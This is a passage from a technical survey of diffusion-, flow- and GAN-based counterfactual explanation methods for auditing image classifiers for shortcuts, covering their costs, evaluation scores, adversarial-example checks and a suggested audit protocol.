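ACE then keeps the areas that changed most, restores the rest from the original, and blends the edges with RePaint, a method that fills in parts of an image with a diffusion model. This last step does not use the classifier, so the image can revert to its old class. Weng and colleagues measured the effect by adding RePaint to a version of their own method. On a sample of 4,000 faces, the flip rate fell from 99.8% to 64% when the target attribute was smile, and from 99.7% to 54% when it was age.

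Their method, FastDiME, keeps DiME's outer loop and replaces the inner run with a single calculation. Solving the noising formula for the clean image gives

x̄_t = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε̄) / √a_t

where ε̄ is the network's noise estimate, which the denoising step needs anyway. For an ideal denoiser, x̄_t is the average of all the clean images that x_t could have come from. An average of many faces is blurry, so early estimates lack detail, but they do not depend on the luck of a random inner run.

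FastDiME takes the classifier's gradient at x̄_t and applies it directly to x_t. Computing the exact gradient would also require backpropagating through the denoising network, as GMD, an earlier guidance method, does. The approximation was faster and worked better. When both methods used the same kind of mask, FastDiME changed the smile prediction for 99.7% of faces, compared with 88.1% for GMD.

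The mask is FastDiME's other addition. From halfway through the denoising, when x̄_t is sharp enough, the method marks the places where x̄_t differs from the original by more than a threshold and enlarges each mark into a small square. With M equal to 1 inside the marked area and 0 outside it, each step then resets

x_t ← M · x_t + (1 − M) · (x₀ noised to step t)

Nobody has to draw the mask, and it can change from step to step. Because the classifier keeps guiding the image after each reset, its prediction still flipped for about 99% of the faces.

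Weng and colleagues made shortcut counterfactuals by guiding FastDiME with detectors of the suspected cues. They removed pacemakers and chest drains from X-rays, and rulers from photographs of moles. FastDiME's images stayed closer to the originals than DiME's on all three tasks, but they also changed the detector's output less. For rulers, the detector's confidence changed by an average of 0.37 with FastDiME and 0.52 with DiME. FastDiME's images may therefore have stayed closer partly because it removed less.

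### What the methods cost

Weng and colleagues timed the methods on the same 1,000 face photographs of 128 × 128 pixels, using one graphics card with 16 GB of memory.

| Method | Time for 1,000 images | Growth in cost | Memory (MiB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 12 h 10 min | T² | 1,600 |
| ACE | 2 h 18 min | N × T | 13,100 |
| GMD | 1 h 46 min | T | 4,200 |
| FastDiME | 46 min | T | 1,600 |
| FastDiME without the mask | 36 min | T | 1,600 |

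T is the number of diffusion steps and N the number of attack steps in ACE. Weng and colleagues report a 20-fold speed-up over DiME for the version without the mask. With the mask, the speed-up is about 16-fold, taking under three seconds per image compared with DiME's 44. This makes it practical to average an effect over a whole test set.

ACE still made the most realistic faces by the usual scores. It only has to move an image across the decision boundary, whereas FastDiME keeps raising the probability of the target class and tends to produce more obvious smiles. An auditor who has to identify the change by eye may prefer the more obvious smile, even though part of it wasn't needed to change the classifier's prediction.

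### Latent diffusion and the problem of helpers

These techniques do not make a classifier harder to fool. Weng and colleagues attribute most of the failures they saw to the guiding classifier. Its prediction flips when the image has hardly changed, and the guidance then stops.

DVCE, a 2022 method by Maximilian Augustin and colleagues, addresses this by adding a second, robust classifier and combining its gradient with that of the audited classifier. Schrodi and colleagues tested what the second classifier contributes by leaving out the audited one. In the examples they show, such as turning a tench into an eel, the images look very similar with and without the audited classifier. These are only a few examples, but they cast doubt on how well DVCE explains the audited classifier.

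LDCE uses a ready-made *latent diffusion model*, such as Stable Diffusion, and needs no second classifier or purpose-built generator. Such a model adds and removes noise in the compressed code of an autoencoder instead of in the pixels. LDCE encodes the image and adds some noise to the code. At each denoising step, it estimates the clean code, decodes it into an image, runs the audited classifier on that image and passes the gradient back to the noisy code.

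On its own, this gave blurry and unrealistic images, so Schrodi and colleagues added a filter. A diffusion model of this kind can estimate the noise in a code z_t with the target class c specified, ε(z_t | c), or without it, ε(z_t). The difference between the two estimates points towards what is typical of the class according to the diffusion model. At each position i in the code, LDCE measures the angle α_i between this direction and the classifier's guidance signal g_i, and applies

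g_i ← g_i if α_i ≤ γ, and g_i ← 0 if α_i > γ

for a chosen limit γ. The filter can delete parts of the classifier's signal but cannot add anything to it.

Schrodi and colleagues tested LDCE on 10,000 ImageNet images with a standard classifier. The filter made the text-guided version's images much more realistic but lowered its flip rate from 98.5% to 84.4%. On three pairs of animal classes, the text-guided version flipped 81%, 98% and 99% of images, about the same as the better of two ACE variants (81%, 95% and 97%), even though its diffusion model had not been trained on ImageNet. Schrodi and colleagues claim a clearer advantage over ACE, but this depends partly on how they interpret a score for similarity to the original image. ACE's developers treated high similarity as a merit, while Schrodi and colleagues treat it as a sign that little of substance changed.

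The filter makes shortcuts much harder to find. Suppose a melanoma classifier relies on rulers, but the diffusion model does not associate rulers with melanoma. Nothing in the diffusion model's direction then matches the classifier's gradient towards drawing a ruler, so the filter is likely to remove that gradient. LDCE did reveal that an age classifier for faces used glasses as a cue, but a diffusion model trained on pictures from the web probably links glasses with age too. Schrodi and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can suppress the classifier's signal, and suggest repeating the search with different random noise. They also warn that general-purpose diffusion models may do badly on biomedical images, in which case a hospital would have to train its own after all.

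### The smooth counterfactual explorer

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that these methods aim for realistic images and small changes, when an explanation should above all be faithful to the classifier. The paper's smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE) filters its gradients through a diffusion model, much as ACE does, and adds three mechanisms.

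A classifier's output can change erratically even among realistic images, so the search may stop at a local irregularity or get stuck where the output is flat. SCE therefore trains a second network, a *smoothed surrogate*, to reproduce the audited classifier's outputs on altered and blended training images, using activation functions that give it smoother gradients. The search follows the surrogate's gradient but stops only when the audited classifier changes its prediction.

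SCE also applies RePaint after every search step, whereas ACE applies it only once, at the end. If repainting then reverts the predicted class, ACE has no later step to correct it. In SCE, the next step starts from the repainted image, so the whole search stays among images that differ from the original in only a few areas.

The *lock* makes the search return more than one reason. DiME, ACE and FastDiME vary their counterfactuals only through different random noise. Once SCE has found a counterfactual, it blocks the changes that produced it and searches again. In Bender and colleagues' illustration, a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. The first counterfactual removes the bow tie, so the second has to change something else, such as the hat. In a test on a real hair-colour classifier, one counterfactual darkened the blond hair and another altered features associated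 with the person's sex, so a method that stopped after the darker hair would have found no problem with the classifier.

Bender and colleagues compared SCE with ACE, DiME and FastDiME on six combinations of data and classifier. For each method they report the flip rate and the share of flips that also change the answer of a fresh copy of the classifier, trained to imitate it from different starting weights. The second figure is meant to weed out adversarial examples. Multiplying the two gives the share of all images with a counterfactual that passes both tests:

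- On ordinary faces, with smiling as the class, SCE came last with 75%, while ACE reached 97%.
- On faces where smiling went together with a planted copyright tag, SCE reached 94% and the others 19% or less.
- On tumour slides where every malignant sample came from one hospital and every benign one from another, SCE reached 53%, FastDiME 47%, DiME 41% and ACE 17%.

SCE's advantage is thus very large on one kind of planted shortcut but modest on the tumour slides. The test also suits SCE, because SCE searches for counterfactuals using one imitation of the classifier and is then tested on a second one.

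An ablation removed the mechanisms one at a time, using synthetic pictures of a grey square on a grey background whose brightness is a planted shortcut. Removing the surrogate cut the flip rate from 100% to 2%. ACE flipped only 3.4% of the pictures. However, like the perceptual metric of Zaher and colleagues, the surrogate may hide a weak response to a faint cue.

### Flow matching

Flow matching trains a network to move samples along a path from one distribution to another. Take a starting point z₀, a destination z₁ and the straight line between them, z_t = (1 − t) z₀ + t z₁ for t from 0 to 1. The network v learns to predict the velocity at each point by minimising the average of

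‖v(z_t, t, c) − (z₁ − z₀)‖²

over many random pairs, where c is extra information such as a class label. To move a new sample, the user starts at one end and follows the predicted velocity to the other. Unlike ordinary diffusion sampling, this adds no fresh noise on the way, and it can run backwards.

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, apply flow matching to the latent codes of an autoencoder or GAN. The starting points are random noise, the destinations are codes of images, and c is the label that the audited classifier gives each image. A counterfactual then takes two movements, which together make a leap:

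1. *Lift*: run the flow backwards under the current label, from the image's code towards noise.
2. *Land*: run it forwards under the target label, back to a code that decodes into an image.

The lift is meant to remove whatever the label determines and keep the rest, such as handwriting style. Cao and colleagues support this with a theorem that an optimally trained flow loses exactly the class information during the lift. In their toy problem, where a point's class is the square it lies in, points at the same relative position in different squares end up close together after the lift.

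A full leap replaces all the class information at once, so LeapFactual scales the velocity down and makes many partial leaps, checking the classifier after each. It can also continue after the prediction flips, making the landing slightly stronger than the lift so that the image becomes more typical of the target class. Cao and colleagues call the results reliable counterfactuals because they are meant to cross the true boundary between the classes as well as the classifier's learned one.

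The method is attractive to an auditor because it needs only the classifier's predictions, not its gradients. On handwritten digits, 98.7% of the counterfactuals received the intended class, compared with 82.8% for a gradient search in the latent space of the same autoencoder, and they kept the strokes closer to the original. On 1,024 generated faces of 1024 × 1024 pixels, with CLIP (a model that matches images to text) used in place of human annotators, ten leaps changed the label in 95.7% of cases. Cao and colleagues suggest that their images could help identify shortcut learning, but leave testing this to future work.

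LeapFactual has to move an image towards noise and back. In *CounterFlow*, Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026) instead train a flow that goes directly from an image of one class to an image of another, in pixel space. For each training image x₀ that the classifier assigns to class y₀, they pick the most similar image, x₁, from a batch assigned to class y₁, measuring similarity between autoencoder codes. The flow learns to predict x₁ − x₀ given both labels. A second loss term penalises the flow if the classifier does not assign y₁ to the image reached by a short step along the predicted velocity. This term's weight grows towards the end of the path. Once trained, the flow needs one 40-step pass along the path per image.

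CounterFlow reached the target class for 99.6% of handwritten digits and 100% of images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes. FastDiME reached it for 16% of the photographs, with about 900 times as much computation per image. FastDiME achieved 99% on faces, so the 16% is weak evidence about the method in general and may reflect the pretrained diffusion models it had to use. On the digits, LeapFactual needed far less computation than CounterFlow and stayed closer to the originals, but its images were less typical of the target class.

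Both flows must be trained separately for each audited classifier, and neither was tested on medical images in these studies. A more basic problem is that they learn from the differences between images with different labels, so, like PLACE's probability term, they can add a pacemaker even if the classifier ignores it. CounterFlow still flipped the classifier's prediction for 68.9% of the photographs when the classifier's loss term was switched off and the flow learned only from labelled pairs.

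### Choices that limit what an audit can find

The noise level limits how much the image can change. With too little noise, the outline of a pacemaker survives and the denoiser tends to restore it. With too much, the original anatomy is lost and the generator fills in its own, so several features change that the classifier's guidance didn't target. The equivalent of checking a GAN's reconstruction is to add the same amount of noise to the image, denoise it without guidance, and run the classifier on the result.

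A mask suits local cues such as a pacemaker or a ruler, but it makes cues that cover the whole image hard to show. A change in contrast or grain may be too faint at any one point to pass the threshold, and the method then erases it at every step. Sevellec and colleagues left out MaskDiME, a 2026 descendant of DiME, for a related reason, because it confines edits to one region and the classes they study can differ across the whole image. Running the search with and without the mask is an easy check. If the prediction flips only without the mask, that suggests a diffuse cue or an adversarial pattern.

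Access to gradients affects whether the images can separate a shortcut from a confound. DiME, ACE, FastDiME and LDCE change the image in directions to which the audited classifier responds, although the generator also changes correlated features. LeapFactual can audit a commercial product that returns only a label, but it changes the image according to which features tend to occur with each label. Its images can therefore suggest a possible shortcut, which the auditor has to test separately. LeapFactual makes this problem worse by continuing to change the image after the classifier's prediction has flipped. CounterFlow has the same drawback, since in most of its examples the class flips early and the rest of the path only makes the image more typical of the new class.

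Working in a compressed space makes large changes easier but small ones harder to trust. Ha and Bender adapted ACE and a latent diffusion method to networks that output a number, such as a person's age. The pixel version changed fewer things, while the latent version produced better images and allowed larger semantic changes. But the autoencoder loses fine detail. Even for 32 × 32 photographs, Sevellec and colleagues excluded LeapFactual because they expected reconstruction errors to dominate. Working in pixels avoids this problem, but shrinking the image first still loses detail. Weng and colleagues reduced their medical images to 224 × 224 pixels, which can remove the finest traces of a scanner before the diffusion model adds any noise.

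## Checking that a counterfactual image explains the classifier

The search for a counterfactual stops when the audited classifier assigns the altered image to the target class, so every successful counterfactual shows that the classifier classifies the two images differently, but not which difference between them caused the change. The cause may be a pattern too faint to notice, or the generator may have altered several features when the classifier responds to only one. The scores that researchers usually publish don't directly measure either possibility.

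### The usual scores

The *flip rate* is the share of counterfactual images that the classifier assigns to the intended class. Adversarial examples also flip the class, so a search that produces only adversarial examples can still reach a flip rate of 100%.

The *confidence change* is the average absolute difference between the classifier's output on the original image and on the counterfactual. Unlike the flip rate, it counts a move from 0.01 to 0.99 as larger than a move from 0.49 to 0.51. But it favours methods that keep altering the image after the class has flipped.

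*Distance to the original* can be measured in pixels, in the features of another network, or, for faces, in the output of a face-recognition network. A small distance seems desirable because a counterfactual should change only what matters, but adversarial examples and failed edits also have small distances. When *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) compared methods on handwritten digits, the method that best preserved the original did so because its edits had little effect.

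The *mean number of attributes changed* is a score for images of faces. A separate network labels each image with attributes such as smiling or blond hair, and the score is the average number of labels that differ between the original and the counterfactual. It misses any change that has no label, such as a new mark in the background.

The *Fréchet inception distance* (FID) measures realism. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of features, and the score compares the mean μ and covariance matrix C of those features in two sets of images:

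FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The FID is zero when the two sets have the same mean and covariance. Counterfactuals keep most of their originals' pixels, so comparing them with those originals lowers the FID, and a method that returned every photograph unchanged would score zero.

ACE's developers therefore introduced the *split FID*. As *MaskDiME* (2026) describes it, the evaluator randomly divides the data into two halves, makes counterfactuals from one half, compares them with the real images in the other, and averages the FID over ten repetitions. This removes the advantage that counterfactuals gain by copying pixels from the comparison set. Unchanged photographs would still score very well because they are real. Neither version of the FID uses the audited classifier's output in its formula.

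### How the scores rank the methods

Weng and colleagues compared the diffusion methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with attribute labels. These are some of their results for adding or removing a smile. The two versions of ACE penalise pixel changes differently, and FastDiME-2 runs the search a second time with a fixed mask from the first run.

| Method | FID | Split FID | Face similarity | Attributes changed | Confidence change | Flip rate |
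|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, absolute differences | 1.27 | 3.97 | 0.874 | 2.94 | 0.72 | 97.6% |
| ACE, squared differences | 1.90 | 4.56 | 0.867 | 2.77 | 0.59 | 84.3% |
| DiME | 3.17 | 4.89 | 0.729 | 3.72 | 0.82 | 97.2% |
| FastDiME | 4.18 | 6.13 | 0.758 | 3.12 | 0.82 | 99.0% |
| FastDiME-2 | 3.33 | 5.49 | 0.773 | 3.06 | 0.83 | 99.4% |

The first version of ACE has the best realism and similarity, and FastDiME-2 has the best flip rate and confidence change. The second version of ACE changes the fewest attributes but fails to flip the class for nearly one face in six. Its FID excludes these failures because Weng and colleagues calculate FID only on counterfactuals that flipped the class.

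Even two scores for the same property can rank methods differently. When the target was age, FastDiME changed fewer attributes than the first version of ACE (2.65 against 3.20). But it did worse on correlation difference (3.80 against 2.94, where lower is better), which DiME's developers introduced to make up for the weaknesses of the attribute count.

In a more recent comparison, the choice of FID changes which method ranks higher. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports results for age on CelebA-HQ, a higher-quality version of the face data. ACE has a better FID than DiME (9.7 to 17.8) but a worse split FID (33.95 to 26.54). ACE's images were much closer to their originals, which probably explains its better FID. ACE flipped only 63% of the faces, compared with 95% for DiME, although it had flipped 96% in Weng and colleagues' age test.

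Scores from different data sets are not comparable. For example, in the same 2025 paper, ACE's FID ranges from 78 to 140 across three pairs of ImageNet animal classes.

A method's flip rate also depends on how strongly the user sets it to edit the image. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), a baseline method reached a flip rate of 100% only at a split FID above 24, and it produced artefacts such as glowing teeth. Cao and colleagues found a milder tradeoff for LeapFactual. Raising the number of leaps from 5 to 20 increased the flip rate from 71% to 99%, while the perceptual distance from the original rose only from 0.149 to 0.180, compared with 0.555 between randomly paired faces. A fair comparison therefore needs each method's realism and distance at several flip rates.

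Averages also hide individual failures that a person would notice. In one case from Weng and colleagues, ACE was supposed to add a smile but produced a natural-looking face with no noticeable smile. In another, every method changed more than the smile.

### Telling counterfactuals from adversarial examples

Dombrowski and colleagues used three tests to check that their latent searches did not simply produce adversarial examples. On CelebA, the audited network classified hair as blond or not blond with 94% accuracy.

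They first ran a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier trained to 85% accuracy on the same task, on the altered images. Its predictions matched the new label significantly more often for counterfactuals than for adversarial examples. We would expect this if the counterfactuals had blonder hair, because noise tailored to one network's weights often has no effect on a different model.

They saw the same contrast with the network that counts pedestrians. Adversarial noise made it mark heads where nobody was standing, but a separately trained network still located the pedestrians correctly.

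The next test was to look up the ten training photographs nearest to each altered image and check their true labels. The neighbours of counterfactuals were labelled blond more often than those of the originals or the adversarial examples.

Finally, they measured how far originals, adversarial examples and counterfactuals were from the training images. In pixel space, the distances looked the same for all three. In the latent space of the normalizing flow, adversarial examples were farther away, as expected if they are off the data manifold. Adversarial examples were also very close to their own originals in pixel space, but in latent space they were farther from their originals than counterfactuals were.

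The latent-distance result is partly a consequence of the method, which searches for counterfactuals in that same latent space. The nearest-neighbour test avoids this, but it doesn't involve the audited classifier, so a photograph whose hair colour had been changed with editing software would probably pass it.

Agreement from a second classifier is better evidence that the change is more than noise. However, the second classifier learns from the same photographs and may pick up the same confounds, so its agreement does not show which visible changes mattered to the audited network. It can also disagree when the counterfactual is correct, if the audited network relies on a subtle shortcut that the simpler model never learned.

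Bender and colleagues retested counterfactuals on a copy trained to imitate the audited classifier. This reduces this second problem because the copy should inherit the shortcut. On their face images with a planted copyright tag, DiME flipped the classifier's prediction on 88.5% of images, but only 12.4% of those flips passed the retest.

Dombrowski and colleagues regard a large study with human raters as the most reliable evaluation. The user studies they found in earlier work were small, with 9 to 60 participants.

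### Plausibility and faithfulness

A generator that makes counterfactuals realistic may also hide what the classifier has learned. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* that such methods leave the generator to learn what realistic images look like. The counterfactuals then look plausible even if the classifier has learned an implausible representation of the class.

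They illustrate this with a simple network that recognises handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy. Three methods turned the same nine into a "seven". One result was almost indistinguishable from the nine, another looked like an adversarial example, and the third, from REVISE, looked much more like a real seven. The classifier was highly confident that all three were sevens, so its output could not be used to tell which image explained the classifier best.

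Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual x′ for class t *plausible* if it could have come from p(x | t), the true distribution of images in that class. They call it *faithful* if it could have come from p_θ(x | t), the distribution that the classifier, with weights θ, has implicitly learned for the class.

To sample from the second distribution, they start from random pixels and repeatedly apply

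x_new = x − (ε²/2) ∇E_θ(x | t) + ε r

where r is random noise, ε is the step size and the energy E_θ is minus the classifier's raw score for class t. The updates tend to move towards images that the classifier scores highly, and the noise keeps the samples varied. *Unfaithfulness* is a counterfactual's average distance to these samples, and *implausibility* is its average distance to real images of the target class.

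Their own method, ECCCo, searches without a generator. It minimises

loss(f(x′), t) + λ₁ d(x, x′) + λ₂ E_θ(x′ | t) + λ₃ Ω(x′)

The energy term pulls the image towards what the classifier associates with the class. The term Ω penalises uncertainty, measured as the number of labels the classifier cannot rule out at a chosen error rate. The resulting images should look realistic only if the classifier has learned what realistic members of the class look like.

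The image results only modestly support the objection. On the simple digit network, ECCCo had slightly lower unfaithfulness than REVISE (0.243 against 0.248) but much higher implausibility (0.420 against 0.301). On a convolutional network, both methods scored 0.248 on unfaithfulness, and REVISE was again more plausible. All the methods scored between 0.243 and 0.250 on unfaithfulness, although their images looked very different, so the measure may not be sensitive enough to test the objection.

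The gap was clearer on tabular data. For a group of ordinary networks trained on Californian house prices, ECCCo's unfaithfulness was 3.69 and REVISE's was 3.96. The gap disappeared (1.40 against 1.39) for networks that had also learned to generate realistic data. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that plausibility and faithfulness can coincide when the classifier has learned a realistic picture of the data. This offers an auditor limited reassurance, because an auditor usually suspects that the classifier has learned something wrong.

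Constraining the search to realistic images still makes sense. Someone auditing a chest X-ray classifier mainly wants to know how it classifies chest X-rays, and cares much less about how it responds to static. Shortcuts are also features of the training images, so a realistic counterfactual can show that a classifier relies on pacemakers, for example, provided the generator can draw pacemakers and vary them separately from the heart. An unconstrained search tends to return adversarial noise, which may faithfully reflect the classifier but is less likely to show the shortcut.

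Altmeyer and colleagues' objection is stronger against methods such as PLACE and LeapFactual than against a plain latent search. Those methods can add features that the classifier ignores, whereas a plain latent search leaves the image unchanged if the classifier doesn't respond to anything the generator can vary.

Cao and colleagues' "reliable" counterfactuals show that the two goals can diverge. These counterfactuals deliberately move past the classifier's boundary towards the true one. Cao and colleagues trained a weak classifier of galaxy shapes on a fifth of the available data, then retrained it after adding counterfactuals labelled with their target classes. Ordinary counterfactuals lowered its accuracy from 81.1% to 79.7%, while reliable ones raised it to 82.4%. The ordinary ones probably made worse training images because they stopped at the weak classifier's boundary, where its mistakes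 are, but an auditor wants to see those mistakes.

### Fidelity, understandability and sufficiency

Bender and colleagues keep the generator but judge the result by broader criteria, which they adapt from Swartout and Moore's 1993 paper on explaining expert systems.

*Fidelity* requires a plausible change that the classifier responds to strongly. One measure of it is the retest on an imitation of the classifier. Another is the dominant rate, which applies when two features compete, such as the brightness of a square and the brightness of its background. It is how often the counterfactuals change the dominant feature, divided by how often that feature really dominates. A perfect match gives 100%. Bender and colleagues treat higher values as better, but a value above 100% means the method changes the dominant feature too often.

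*Understandability* requires the change to involve few meaningful features. Let Δ be the list of differences between the original and the counterfactual in such features, for example the 40 attributes of CelebA. The score is

sparsity = 1 − avg(|Δ|) / max(|Δ|)

where the average leaves out the largest difference. A score of 1 means that only one feature changed.

*Sufficiency* requires enough information to act on, which may take more than one counterfactual per image. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in two counterfactuals of the same original, then

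diversity = 1 − cos(Δ₁, Δ₂)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between them. On ordinary smiling faces, Bender and colleagues' own method, SCE, scored 0.73 on diversity, compared with 0.19 for ACE and 0.42 for DiME. Its sparsity was similar to ACE's (0.76 against 0.79).

High diversity is desirable only if the classifier uses several features. If it relies on a pacemaker alone, two very different counterfactuals cannot both be good explanations. The scores for fidelity, understandability and sufficiency cover only images whose predicted class flipped, so they mean little without the flip rate. For example, ACE got a perfect retest score on the synthetic squares even though it hardly ever flipped the class there.

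### A protocol for an audit

These scores were designed mostly to compare methods. An auditor with one classifier and one generator needs to know whether to trust that pair, and four checks help determine this.

1. **Encode and decode every test image without an edit, and compare the classifier's outputs.** If x̂ is the unedited reconstruction (for a diffusion model, the image after unguided noising and denoising), the average of |f(x̂) − f(x)| gives the change caused by the generator alone, and the effect of an edit should be well above it. It is best to use the classifier's raw scores, because a probability can stay near 1 while the score behind it drops a long way. The average should also be calculated separately for images with and without the suspected cue, since a faint scanner trace, for example, may be lost from only some of them. Comparing counterfactuals only with reconstructions,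 as Cao and colleagues did for handwritten digits, leaves out whatever the autoencoder lost. Even an unchanged output is not proof that every cue survived, because the classifier may have fallen back on another one.

2. **Repeat the search with other random seeds.** If the pacemaker fades in one run and the heart shrinks in the next, the classifier may use both, or the search may be unstable. Putting each feature back separately helps to tell these apart. Consistent results are not enough either. On the faces with a planted copyright tag, DiME's diversity was 0.00, so repeated runs changed the same attributes, yet most of its flips failed the retest.

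3. **Repeat it with a second generator, preferably of another type and trained on other data.** A change that appears with only one generator may come from that generator. Two generators trained on the same X-rays can share the same entanglement, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between generators from different hospitals.

4. **Test the whole procedure on a planted shortcut.** Weng and colleagues trained classifiers on sets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive images carried the cue, the last being balanced. A sound audit should find strong reliance in the first case and much less in the last. If it shows the cue just as clearly for the balanced classifier, the images reflect the generator more than the classifier. The planted cue should resemble the suspected one, because success with a copyright tag in one corner says little about a faint pattern spread over the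 whole image. Good results without a planted cue are no substitute: ACE flipped 99% of ordinary smiling faces in Bender and colleagues' tests, but only 34% when the copyright tag was present.

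## Looking for a shortcut nobody has named

Researchers can test whether an audit works by planting a known shortcut, but a real audit may begin without any particular shortcut in mind. Class counterfactuals suit this open search only if the people viewing them can recognise real shortcuts without also seeing ones that do not exist.

### From many images to a testable claim

An open search runs roughly as follows:

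1. Generate several class counterfactuals for each of a large number of images, in both directions (diseased to healthy and healthy to diseased).
2. Group the pairs in which similar things changed. One way is to pass both images through a general-purpose encoder, subtract one list of numbers from the other, and cluster the differences.
3. Show each group to people who know the subject, and ask them to describe the change before they judge whether it is medically relevant.
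4. Turn each suspicion into a claim that an experiment could refute.

A shortcut counterfactual can test a claim that specifies the cue, the patients and the direction of the effect. One such claim is that removing the chest tube from X-rays of a collapsed lung, while leaving the lung as it is, lowers the classifier's score for collapsed lung. "The classifier looks at tubes" is too vague to test because it leaves out the patients and the direction of the effect.

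One counterfactual is not enough, because it shows only one way to flip the class of one image. Suppose a shortcut shows up in one counterfactual out of ten, perhaps because few patients have the device the classifier relies on. Ten counterfactuals would then miss it 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and fifty would miss it 0.5% of the time. A single counterfactual can also suggest a shortcut that isn't there, since a tube that fades once may be an artifact of the generator.

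Experts who expect to find something can make the same mistake. As with a planted shortcut, it helps to include pairs from a classifier trained on balanced data, this time without telling the experts which classifier each pair came from.

### Trivial counterfactuals

Many class counterfactuals are correct but useless. For example, most methods change a smile classifier's prediction to "smiling" by adding a smile. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021) calls such a result *trivial* because it changes the attribute that the classifier is supposed to detect. Its method, DiVE, tries to find the other changes that would also flip the class.

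DiVE uses a variational autoencoder trained to give each latent coordinate a separate meaning. It encodes the image as z and searches for n changes ε₁, …, ε_n to that code at the same time. Each code z + ε_i decodes to an image x̃_i, and the search minimises

Σᵢ loss(f(x̃ᵢ), t) + λ Σᵢ (‖x − x̃ᵢ‖₁ + γ ‖εᵢ‖₁) + α √( Σ_{i≠j} cos²(εᵢ, εⱼ) )

The first term flips the predicted class. The second keeps each image close to the original and favours changing few coordinates. The third is smallest when the changes are at right angles to one another in latent space, so it stops the search from returning the same explanation n times.

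Right angles do not guarantee different meanings, because several coordinates may describe different aspects of a smile. DiVE therefore estimates how strongly each coordinate affects the classifier, using the Fisher information matrix

F = average of ∇_z ln p(y | z) ∇_z ln p(y | z)ᵀ

where p(y | z) is the probability that the classifier gives to class y for the decoded image. A large entry on the diagonal marks an influential coordinate, and a large entry elsewhere marks two coordinates that act together. The best version of DiVE clusters the coordinates by these interactions and lets each explanation change only the coordinates in its own cluster. If one cluster contains everything to do with the smile, the other explanations have to flip the class without it.

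Rodríguez and colleagues assume that the most influential coordinates usually belong to the intended attribute. In a classifier that depends mainly on pacemakers, those coordinates would belong to the pacemaker instead. The method still searches each cluster separately, so it should find the pacemaker, but an auditor who skipped the most influential cluster as trivial would miss it.

DiVE was tested on a network that classifies faces as young or not. A second network, trained on far more faces for another task, was used to check whether the person's age had actually changed. A counterfactual counted as a success if the classifier's prediction changed and the second network's prediction differed from the new one. Progressive Exaggeration, an earlier GAN method, succeeded 5% of the time. A plain latent search succeeded 19% of the time, rising to 35% in a latent space with better separated coordinates.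 DiVE reached 44% without the clusters and 51% with them. Much of the improvement therefore came from the latent space.

An adversarial example would also pass this test, because it changes the classifier's prediction but not the second network's. Searching in latent space makes this less likely, but someone still has to look at each image that passes to check whether it shows a real shortcut.

A second experiment shows that counterfactuals can badly misstate the size of a bias. Rodríguez and colleagues trained a smile classifier on faces in which the men smiled and the women did not. When DiVE pushed faces towards "smiling", the judging network classified 89% of the results as male, compared with 16% when DiVE pushed them towards "not smiling", a difference an auditor would probably notice. However, the person's apparent sex changed in only 22% and 36% of the counterfactuals, whereas direct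 estimates of the classifier's bias were 75% and 67%. For a classifier trained without the correlation, apparent sex still changed in 10% and 7% of cases, although the direct estimates were 4% and 0%. How often an attribute changes across a set of counterfactuals is therefore a poor measure of how much the classifier relies on it, and even a sound classifier produces a few suspicious pictures.

In a test on printed letters, with fonts as the planted cue, DiVE also found non-trivial counterfactuals for letters missing from its autoencoder's training data. An auditor can therefore avoid training the generator on the data that gave the classifier its shortcut.

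### Searching one style at a time

An ordinary GAN has no reason to learn a faint sign that matters only to one classifier. StylEx, which Lang and colleagues introduced in *Explaining in Style* (2021), deals with this by training the GAN around the classifier. The generator receives the classifier's output as an extra input, and the training loss includes the term

D_KL[C(x′) ‖ C(x)]

Here C(x) is the classifier's output on the original image, C(x′) is its output on the generator's reconstruction, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The term penalises a reconstruction that looks right to a person but has lost whatever the classifier was using.

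StylEx searches *StyleSpace*, the set of numbers that scale the individual channels inside a StyleGAN generator. A single number often controls one visible property. StylEx changes the numbers one at a time, runs the classifier on each resulting image, and keeps the numbers that change the classifier's output most. The auditor gets a short list of properties, each illustrated by several faces or X-rays in which only that property is meant to change. Changing a given number tends to have the same effect on every image, so much of the grouping is automatic.

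Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, name two main drawbacks of StylEx: it needs a new GAN for each classifier, and people have to label the properties by hand. Their method, DeX, avoids both by not generating images. A language model describes a photograph and splits the description into tags. DeX then subtracts a tag's direction from the photograph's embedding (the list of numbers an encoder computes for it) and checks whether a privacy classifier changes its answer. Every explanation has a name, but the method can only find things that the language model mentions, and a caption is unlikely to mention the grain of a particular scanner.

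Labelling by hand may be a strength when the right people do it. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) applied StylEx to classifiers that predicted things such as race, sex and raised blood pressure from photographs of the eye, images of the retina and chest X-rays. A panel of technical, medical and socio-technical experts reviewed each property that StylEx produced. The study reports that the panel found associations that technical or clinical experts alone would probably have missed. This makes sense for shortcuts because they often come from how hospitals select and photograph patients, which a specialist in the disease may know little about.

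### A dictionary of directions

Many recent classifiers are small networks built on a *foundation model*, a large encoder already trained on a broad collection of images. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) search for counterfactuals in the latent space of such an encoder. Their disentangled diffusion autoencoder (DiDAE) leaves the encoder Φ unchanged and adds a diffusion model trained to turn Φ's embeddings back into images.

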